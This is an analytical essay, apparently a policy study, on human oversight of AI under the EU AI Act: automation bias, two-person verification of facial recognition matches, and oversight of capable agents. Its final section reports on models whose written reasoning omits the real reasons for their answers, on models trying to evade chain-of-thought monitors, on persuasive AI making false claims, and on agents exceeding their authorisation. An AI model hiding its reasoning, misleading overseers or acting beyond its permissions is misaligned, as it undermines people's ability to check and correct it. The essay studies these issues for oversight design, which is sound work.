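The same fear can make judges more lenient when the algorithm recommends leniency. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which Kentucky's judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Judges could point to the recommendation if something went wrong, and Albright suggests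 that this reduced the consequences they faced for mistakes.

Poland's counsellors also had an incentive to accept the system's profiles, because they had to put a signed reason on file only when they changed one. Asking staff why they override a system is useful, since their reasons can reveal faults in it, but asking only about overrides makes agreement the safer choice. An office could also ask for a one-line reason for a random sample of acceptances. Caseworkers would then have to justify some acceptances too, and managers might learn which ones nobody had thought about.

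Requiring staff to justify departing from a system's recommendation does not always deter them. Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case, and still closed a third of them. They could base their justification on the call and the full records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect those records helped. A Polish counsellor with five minutes per interview had much less information to use in a written justification. Time is a likely reason for the difference, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to prove it.

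Targets can undermine oversight even when a caseworker corrects the system. The reform that introduced profiling in Poland also gave job centres with better results extra money, which they could share among staff as bonuses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors then gave places on employment programmes to people who seemed most likely to succeed. Someone a counsellor had moved out of the third profile could therefore still go without help.

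Many of Poland's counsellors already distrusted the algorithm but accepted its results anyway, so making them aware of automation bias would have done little. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returns to the Polish case in *How Context Matters* and argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. The preprint identifies factors relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology that shape oversight in welfare offices. The provider controls the technology, but the deployer or the government controls most of the other factors.

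This is a reason to read Article 26's duty of "support" as covering workload and how managers treat overrides. It also supports Constantino's doubts about oversight in public services.

But relieving the pressure wouldn't be enough. The bail judges were free to override for any reason, and most of their overrides still did harm. Pressure affects how often people override a system, but whether they are right to do so depends more on what they know about the case and how well they use that knowledge.

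### Loss of skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found some evidence among doctors in Poland of the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the video as the doctor watches.

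Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

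The drop came within three months, so the endoscopists probably still knew what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to letting the AI direct their attention and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, the habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but it would do the same harm in the meantime.

The AI may not have caused all of the drop in adenoma detection, or any of it. The study was observational, so the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later three months, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more in any case. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but that can't rule out such causes. A stronger study would also follow doctors over the same period at similar centres that had not introduced AI.

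If the effect is real, it matters in two situations that Article 14 covers. When a hospital stops a faulty system, patients depend on doctors who may now find fewer adenomas than they did before the hospital bought it. When the system is running but misses an adenoma, the doctor has to find it without a prompt, and that skill seems to have declined. The study did not measure how often doctors caught what the AI had missed, so the second danger is inferred from the first.

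The Allegheny study raises the same concern, although its call workers coped well with wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues give as one likely reason that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether workers who started after the launch would do as well, but nobody had the data to answer because the study ended less than a year and a half after the tool arrived. An office that introduces a system today still has staff who remember how to work without it, so its early results may overstate how well human oversight works.

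The benefits office could hide the recommendation on some claims and also have new staff work without recommendations for their first few months. The evidence from the Polish doctors and the American call workers does not show how much practice is enough.

### Field studies and experiments compared

Only observation of real offices could have shown that Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits over several years, or that a coming election changed what judges did. Such observation can also cover faults that no ethics committee would let researchers create. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied hotline workers who had been shown false scores about real children because of a software error.

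Experiments are better than observational data at finding causes. The Allegheny data can't show whether workers coped with wrong scores because of their training, their access to records or the time they had. It also can't show whether displaying the values behind each score would have helped. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Researchers could settle the question about the display by running an experiment with a few dozen call workers and invented cases.

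Field data can be almost useless for judging overrides when the right answers aren't known. If Angelova and colleagues had not used the near-random assignment of cases, their data would have fit anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Most offices either don't assign cases at random or have only a few overseers, so they could not tell whether overrides help, however many years of logs they kept.

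Researchers can also study only the offices that give them access. Allegheny County disclosed the fault in its system and shared its data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon. Poland's ministry kept its scoring formula secret until a court ordered its disclosure. Offices that are open about their mistakes may well be better run than average. If so, the published field studies make oversight look more effective than it usually is.

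An office can get some of the benefits of both methods by hiding the system's recommendation on a few random claims. If senior staff establish the right answer for those claims and for a random sample of the rest, the office can compare caseworkers' decisions with and without the system under the usual workload. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether caseworkers' unaided decisions were getting worse.

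## Two-person verification of biometric identification

Article 14 mostly lets providers and deployers decide how many people oversee a system. But for remote biometric identification, where a false match can get an innocent person arrested, paragraph 5 says at least two people must check a match before the deployer acts on it. The protection this adds depends on how often the second person catches mistakes that the first one missed.

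### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the purpose of such a system must be to establish who somebody is, that person must play no active part, and the system must compare their biometric data with a reference database. The data can come from a person's face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. To play an active part, people must do something, such as step up to a sensor and face it. A sign announcing the cameras is not enough.

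The table applies these conditions to examples from the draft and from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page.

| Use | Does the two-person rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After an incident, a stadium compares faces from its CCTV with a database | Yes | Visitors took no active part |
| A stadium checks faces at the entrance against a list of banned fans | No | Visitors step in front of the camera to get in |
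| A border gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in her own passport | No | The gate only verifies who she claims to be |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database for her face | Yes | The search could identify her as somebody else |
| Police compare a mugshot taken in custody with a database | No | The suspect takes part in the formal photograph |
| Police follow a man on CCTV by his red scarf | No | A scarf is not biometric data |

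The condition about active involvement has some odd results. The two-person rule would not protect a man photographed in custody, even though he has little choice about the photograph and a false match could hurt him as much as one from CCTV. Yet the draft counts software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive as remote identification, so an archivist who used it to identify the finance minister in old footage would need a colleague to confirm the match before the broadcaster acted on it.

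### What the two people must do

Under the text published by the European Commission, the deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose somebody throws a flare at a football match, and the stadium's software matches his face to a season-ticket holder. Before the stadium bans the ticket holder, two people must each compare the images and conclude that they show the same man. If either is unsure, the stadium can't act on the identification. A very literal reading of Article 14(5) would even forbid looking up where the ticket holder was sitting, but that restriction would hinder the required verification.

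Paragraph 5 is worded more strictly than paragraph 4, which requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do certain things "as appropriate and proportionate". Under paragraph 5, the oversight measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. A provider could meet this duty by designing the software to release a name only after two people have confirmed the match from separate accounts.

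The Act doesn't define "separately". At a minimum, the second person must do her own check, so a manager who countersigns a colleague's report without looking at the faces doesn't count. Whether the second person may know what the first decided is less clear. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system. The operator who ran the search and picked out the ticket holder can therefore be one of the verifiers, even though she has already decided on a match.

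The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and that it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs of these systems must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

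An authority could tell from these logs who checked the flare-thrower's match, but not necessarily what each person decided, when they decided it, or whether the second person saw the first one's decision. A provider should record those details too. If the log showed that the second person routinely confirmed matches four seconds after the first person did, an authority would have good reason to doubt that she was checking them.

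### The exemption for police, border and asylum authorities

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". A police force cannot exempt itself, because the judgement has to come from law. But the Act doesn't specify whether a law must mention the two-person rule expressly or can just set up a different procedure that leaves no room for a second check. Requiring an express decision seems better, since otherwise any statute that doesn't mention verification might count as an exemption.

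Requiring two people would be difficult in some situations. Someone who walks past a live camera covers about 40 metres in half a minute, so officers who wait for two confirmations may lose them. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. These are arguments only for narrow exemptions. A detective who searches a database for a burglar's face a week after the burglary, for example, can wait for a colleague.

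No national law yet appears to have clearly used the exemption. One possible case is section 15b of Germany's Asylum Act, which already lets the asylum office compare applicants' biometric data with material on the internet. According to the explanatory notes to the 2024 bill, the power was meant to comply with Article 14, which suggests that Germany did not use the exemption but doesn't settle the matter. The civil rights organisation GFF (2026) objects to a plan to remove some of the section's safeguards, including protection for the most private sphere of life. The asylum office might also argue that it needs no exemption, because an applicant who sits for a photograph takes an active part, like the suspect in custody.

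Sweden has concentrated on permission to search. The Swedish Government's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) proposes a permit procedure for the police, the security service and customs when they search recorded material for suspects or convicted offenders. A committee report from Sweden's parliament describes a separate bill on live facial recognition, under which a prosecutor or court must give permission. In urgent cases, police could start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours. A permit does not replace a second verifier, because the court grants it before the software has identified anyone.

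If legislators use the exemption widely, the two-person rule will mainly bind stadiums, shops and broadcasters, which have no power of arrest. That would be strange, because recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

### Decisions based solely on a match

The exemption in Article 14(5) does not affect two other provisions that restrict what police can do with a match. Article 5(3) covers live identification in public places, which police may use only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Article 26(10) covers identification from recorded material. Both forbid decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person if they are based solely on the system's output. The ban for live systems has applied since February 2025, but Article 14 does not yet apply.

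The bans must require more than having a person look at the match first, because Article 14 already requires human oversight. The Commission's draft describes the ban in Article 26(10) as additional to that requirement. As an example of further analysis, it says police might check whether the person was somewhere else at the time. On this reading, two officers who agree that two photographs show the same face have met the two-person rule but still lack grounds for an arrest.

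Article 26(10) also requires police to get authorisation for targeted searches for a suspect or convicted offender, either from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it before the search or within 48 hours of starting. They must also record each use of the system in the police file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities (Article 26 as published by the European Commission).

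But the authorisation requirement does not cover the "initial identification" of a potential suspect. Under the draft's distinction, police carry out an initial identification when they try to find out who the man in burglary footage is, and a targeted search when they already have a suspect and want to know where he went. A false match is most dangerous in an initial identification, since it can implicate a person with no connection to the crime, and no judge has to approve the search. If national law also exempts the police from two-person verification, the remaining safeguards are the ban on relying solely on the match and a single overseer's ability to notice errors.

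### What a second verifier adds

Suppose a verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. This figure and those that follow are illustrative, though 20% is plausible. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports error rates of up to 20% in laboratory tests, even with high-quality photographs taken in good light. If two verifiers err independently, both wrongly confirm 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches.

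If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is higher. Let *p* be the probability that each verifier confirms a match and *r* the correlation between their verdicts. The probability that both confirm it is:

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. Either verifier can also block a true match, and the same formula can be used to calculate how often this happens. Suppose each verifier confirms 90% of true matches.

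| | Both confirm a false match | Both confirm a true match |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier only | 20% | 90% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 81% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 90% |

Suppose the software produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false. A single verifier would confirm 20 of the false ones and 810 of the 900 true ones. Two independent verifiers would both confirm only 4 of the false ones, but also only 729 of the true ones.

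An office could get some of this protection more cheaply by telling its one verifier to be stricter. On the textbook assumptions used earlier for the caseworker, a single verifier strict enough to confirm only 81% of true matches would wrongly confirm about 11% of false ones, compared with 4% for two independent verifiers. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two verifiers, the pair would wrongly confirm 12% of false matches, compared with about 14% for one strict verifier who confirms the same share of true matches. The office would then get very little extra protection for the second salary.

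### Why verifiers make the same mistakes

The best evidence about people who check facial recognition results comes from Australia's passport office. Its software compares each applicant's photo with existing passport photos and shows staff the most similar ones, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photos. Participants saw an applicant's photo and eight candidate photos, and had up to 18 seconds to decide which candidate, if any, was the applicant.

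The 24 passport officers who did such checks in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained participants, mostly students. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%. Errors were about as common when the applicant wasn't on the list and the only possible mistake was to pick a stranger. The error rate for a single match could be much lower, because a list of eight candidates gives an officer eight chances to pick a stranger. An officer who mistook each stranger for the applicant 8% of the time would pick somebody from about half of all lists of eight strangers.

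White and colleagues suggest that the task was so hard because the software had searched more than a million photographs for the closest look-alikes. This matters for independence because both verifiers see the same look-alike, and keeping them apart prevents only the mistakes they pass on to each other. In a hypothetical set of 300 false matches, 100 might be such close look-alikes that each verifier confirms 60% of them, while neither confirms any of the other 200. Each verifier would wrongly confirm 60 of the 300, or 20%. Even if they never communicated, both would confirm 36 of the look-alikes, or 12% of the total, the same result as a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

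Better verifiers would help, but a deployer can't choose them by seniority. Individual scores in the passport study ranged from 20% to 85% and had no relation to years in the job. In the earlier *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers had an easier task, comparing a photo with the live person holding it. They accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos, and neither experience nor training explained why some did very well. Article 14(5) requires both competence and training, but training doesn't reliably indicate competence at face matching, so a deployer has to test for it directly.

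*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) provides stronger evidence for a second person. Several groups, including 57 forensic facial examiners, compared 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners could take their time and use their own tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median examiner scored 0.93. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one examiner working alone, so they can't all have made the same mistakes.

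The best algorithm in that study scored 0.96, and combining its rating with one examiner's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. Two people are probably more likely to make the same mistakes than a person and an algorithm are. The Act requires two people, so an office can't replace one of them with software. It could add a second algorithm from a different company as an extra check, since rerunning the one that produced the match would add no information.

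The examiners also gave graded ratings, so one person's strong doubt could outweigh another's weak confidence. Article 14(5) reduces each opinion to a yes or no. Two verifiers who both think a match is barely good enough would satisfy the rule, even though their combined doubts might be a good reason to stop.

### When one verifier influences the other

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a verdict, supposedly from a computer or another person, that the faces were the same or different. The verdict shifted their ratings by about one step on the response scale. They could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with a verdict as without one, so they were still looking at the faces. The verdict changed how much similarity they needed to call two faces a match.

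A person's verdict influenced the volunteers as much as a computer's did, even though they trusted people less at this task. So a second verifier who sees "confirmed by officer 1" will probably confirm more matches, both true and false. The software's own verdict would also influence her, even if her colleague's answer were hidden.

People may also make less effort when they share a job. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less, and detected fewer of its failures, than people who did so alone.

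In a later experiment, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people searched circuit boards for defects. Towards the end, those working alone found an average of 4.2 out of 5 defects, while those who believed a robot had already checked the boards found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the task, so a log of how long each verifier took might not reveal the problem.

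None of these three experiments involved faces. Comparing two photographs is also a more definite task than watching instruments for a fault that may never come, so verifiers may stay more attentive. Still, each verifier under Article 14(5) knows that somebody else must agree before the deployer can act, which gives both an excuse to be less careful.

### Misidentifications that passed human checks

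In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. An analyst at the Michigan State Police had searched a database for a face from blurry security footage, and Williams's old driving licence photo was the ninth candidate on the list. The analyst's report warned that the result was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same footage. During questioning, Williams held a still from the footage next to his face, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Police still didn't release him until that evening, after about 30 hours in custody.

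More than one person had supported the identification of Williams, but they all relied on the same poor footage and the same old photograph. The line-up increased the risk of error, because the software had already selected someone who resembled the thief, and a person comparing the footage with six faces would naturally choose the closest one. Nobody checked where Williams had been that day. Two trained verifiers might have rejected the match, but the requirement for other evidence would have protected him more reliably. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, and not to hold a line-up based on one without independent evidence.

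Officers can also fail to recognise a false match after meeting the person flagged. In February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson. Officers held him for up to half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identification.

Such errors are rare relative to the number of faces scanned. For the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and 962 arrests resulting from live facial recognition. None of the ten people falsely identified was arrested. Eight of them were Black, and although ten cases are too few to measure a racial difference precisely, the disparity is large enough to deserve investigation.

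The force expresses its false alerts as 0.0003% of all faces, which is not very useful to an overseer, who sees only the alerts. With 962 arrests and ten false alerts, roughly 1% of alerts or fewer were false. The count of ten includes only the mistakes officers discovered, since a false alert that nobody noticed would have been recorded as a true one.

If 1% of alerts are false, 1,000 alerts would include ten false ones. With the illustrative figures above, a second independent verifier would prevent between one and two wrongful confirmations but block 89 more true matches. That might well be too many if the matches concern people wanted for violent crimes, but acceptable if they concern unpaid fines. This trade-off strengthens the case for an exemption in live policing, but much less so for searches of recorded footage like the one in Detroit, where the software returns a list of candidates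 and nearly all of them are wrong.

### Making the second check count

The simplest improvement is to hide the first verdict until the second verifier has recorded her own. This requires only a change to the software, and it is the natural meaning of "separately". The provider should also hide the software's similarity score and ranking from both verifiers. If the operator who ran the search has already seen the score or ranking, two other people should verify the identification.

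Both verifiers will still know that the software proposed the match. An office can weaken that cue by mixing in known false pairs, including close look-alikes, and some known true ones. White and colleagues suggest planting known matches in the lists to measure users' errors at work. With both kinds of pairs, the office would learn each verifier's error rates and how often two verifiers fail on the same pair, which shows how correlated their errors are. Scoring verifiers individually should also make it harder for either to rely on the other's diligence.

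Where possible, the two verifiers should use different pairs of images. One could compare the face from the footage with the ticket holder's registration photo, and the other could compare it with a more recent picture. People who look alike in one photograph often look different in another, so this helps prevent mistakes that both verifiers might make even when neither sees the other's verdict. Non-facial evidence, such as a phone record or a ticket scan at another gate, is better still.

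The office also needs a rule for disagreements. It could ask a third person whenever the first two differ, and act if two of the three confirm the match. With the illustrative figures and independent errors, this panel would confirm 97% of true matches and 10% of false ones, both better than a single verifier. The Act's wording, "at least two natural persons", seems to allow this.

But it also seems to allow an office to keep asking until two people confirm a match. If the office can ask five people, the chance of getting two confirmations of a false match is 26%, which is higher than the chance of a false confirmation with one verifier. The office therefore has to fix the size of the panel in advance and log refusals as well as confirmations.

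## Whether the duties hold for more capable systems

Most systems that Annex III covers are narrow. A credit-scoring model produces a score from a fixed set of data, and the evidence so far on overseers applies to it with little adjustment. A general-purpose language model becomes high-risk only if its intended purpose is a high-risk use. But companies already build recruitment tools on such models, and a benefits office may soon be able to buy an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input between them.

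Suppose the office buys an agent that handles whole claims. It requests missing payslips, compares them with tax records, updates the file, drafts the decision and schedules the payment. The caseworker still has to understand the system, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to overrule or stop it. Greater capability makes each of these tasks harder, for different reasons.

### Understanding work that takes hours

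The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

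These figures don't transfer directly to a benefits office. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers a computer can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents complete far shorter tasks at work than such benchmarks suggest. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

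Even when an agent does only an hour of a caseworker's work, she can no longer check a claim by glancing at a payslip. She can repeat the work, which defeats the purpose of the agent, or read the agent's own account of what it did.

That account may leave out factors that affected the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions, then examined the cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model can write plausible reasoning that omits the real reason for its answer. If an agent refuses a claim partly because of the claimant's postcode, its written reasoning may discuss only income.

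Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on hard tasks, models struggled to hide what they were doing from software that read their reasoning. A caseworker can therefore learn something from an agent's notes on a complicated calculation, but she shouldn't treat a tidy explanation of a simple refusal as proof of how the agent reached it.

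It is still useful to know where a system fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. METR could distinguish these groups because it runs each task six times. A provider could also run sample claims several times each and use the instructions to list the kinds that the agent always gets wrong, as Article 13 would require. For kinds of claim that the agent only sometimes gets wrong, knowing the kind doesn't tell the caseworker whether the agent got a particular claim wrong.

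### Over-reliance on a persuasive system

An overseer may accept a wrong output because the system is usually right or because it argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success, but AI still shifted opinions by 6 percentage points more than they did.

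When the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, the gap shrank to about 4 points. It disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply, and the unrestricted AI averaged 294. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. People were very poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

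Unlike overseers, these participants had no duty to check anything, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them, which a sensible provider of a benefits system would not do. AI's advantage over human persuaders was also a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Most of AI's effect had faded when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, but that would be too late to help a claimant whose caseworker decides within the hour.

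The finding about length is the most useful one for a provider. A caseworker who reads 300 fluent words justifying each refusal has a lot to be convinced by and little time to check it. The provider could limit the system to two or three claims, each shown beside the document that supports it. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this on overseers, but it takes little work and fits the evidence that explanations help when people can check them quickly.

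### Overriding a system that is usually right

In several medical trials, the system alone did better than the people using it. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who consulted it in the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. The gap was much larger in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. This was partly because participants left out details the models needed, which a trained overseer would do less often.

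A better design can close much of the gap between the AI alone and the people using it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and pointed out where they disagreed. The clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary reference works. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could have been due to chance.

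Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis compared each human-AI pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, so a better model can make the pair more accurate than before and still leave it further behind the model working alone. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't support the inference Wilson and colleagues draw from it, that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes when people use them.

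But review does harm once a system is accurate enough. The table applies the earlier error-rate inequality to increasingly accurate systems. The ratio is the share of errors the overseer corrects divided by the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides.

| System wrong in | Ratio must exceed | Highest tolerable rate of wrongful overrides if she corrects 60% of errors | The same if she corrects 30% |
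|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of claims | 9 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 5% of claims | 19 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% of claims | 99 | 0.61% | 0.30% |
| 0.1% of claims | 999 | 0.06% | 0.03% |

With the best of these systems, a caseworker who corrects 60% of errors adds as many errors as she removes if she wrongly overrides just one in about 1,700 correct recommendations. She will probably also correct a smaller share of errors than before, because a better system no longer makes the obvious ones. The last column shows that this halves the rate of wrongful overrides that would cancel out her corrections.

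However, deployers also give better systems harder work. On tasks at its 50% time horizon, a model fails half the time by definition, so the ratio only has to exceed 1 and almost any informed review helps. But correcting an error may mean redoing several hours of work. An office that uses a capable agent therefore has to worry about wrongful overrides when the claims are simple, and about errors that nobody has time to find when the claims are very complicated.

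### More work than people can review

At software companies, AI has already produced work faster than people could check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges them.

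By April 2026 the average developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled roughly 90% of them as written by AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI software reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

Human review also became shallower. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It seems that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved nearly all the extra pull requests with just a click.

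Quality did not get worse on the available measures. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects, including any that take longer to surface. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught very little, or the faults they would have caught may not have shown up yet.

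*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives less clear evidence from the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But that group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

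This code may not have been part of a high-risk system, but a benefits office would have the same problem. If an agent lets the office decide 2,800 claims a week instead of 900 and it keeps its twelve caseworkers, the time they have for each claim falls from 25 minutes to about 8. A system can meet Article 14 when it is sold and become impossible to oversee a year later because the deployer has increased the volume. The deployer would then be failing in its duty to support its overseers, but the provider could help by stating in the instructions how many claims one person can properly review in a day.

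### Stopping an agent safely

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond what the companies had authorised. Any office that uses an agent therefore needs to be able to stop it, but a button that cuts the power may not halt it in a safe state.

One reason is speed. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. If the benefits agent takes an action every two seconds and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice and understand a fault, the agent will have taken 150 actions before she tries to stop it. If the office runs twenty copies at once, they will have taken 3,000. Because the copies run the same software, they share the fault, and stopping only the one she is watching isn't enough.

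Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose it moves a family from one benefit to another by closing the old claim and then opening a new one. If the supervisor stops it between the two steps, the family has neither benefit. A well-designed stop function would complete the second step or reverse the first. It can do that inside the office's own database, but it can't unsend a letter, and it may have no control over a request that the agent has already passed to a bank's software.

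*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. It also recommends software that traces dependencies between the agent's planned actions. If the transfer of one family's benefit is waiting for approval, the agent can continue with everything that doesn't depend on it. This removes a common reason for weakening oversight, which is that a single held action blocks all the others. But the software must identify the dependencies correctly, which will be difficult in an office with old databases and many exceptions.

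Stopping an agent safely also depends on caseworkers who can still decide claims themselves. Two years of confirming its actions may erode that skill, as using AI may have eroded the skills of the Polish endoscopists.

### Using AI to check AI

If people can't review everything, a second AI system could check the agent's work against the documents and show the caseworker only what looks wrong.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger language model by having two copies of the model debate. The copies argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, so they decided from the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Weaker language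 models acting as judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the debate.

Debate has worked less well on other tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge lacked skill rather than information. A caseworker who hasn't had time to open the file is more like the judge who lacks information, while one who doesn't understand the tax rules for partnerships is more like the judge who lacks skill.

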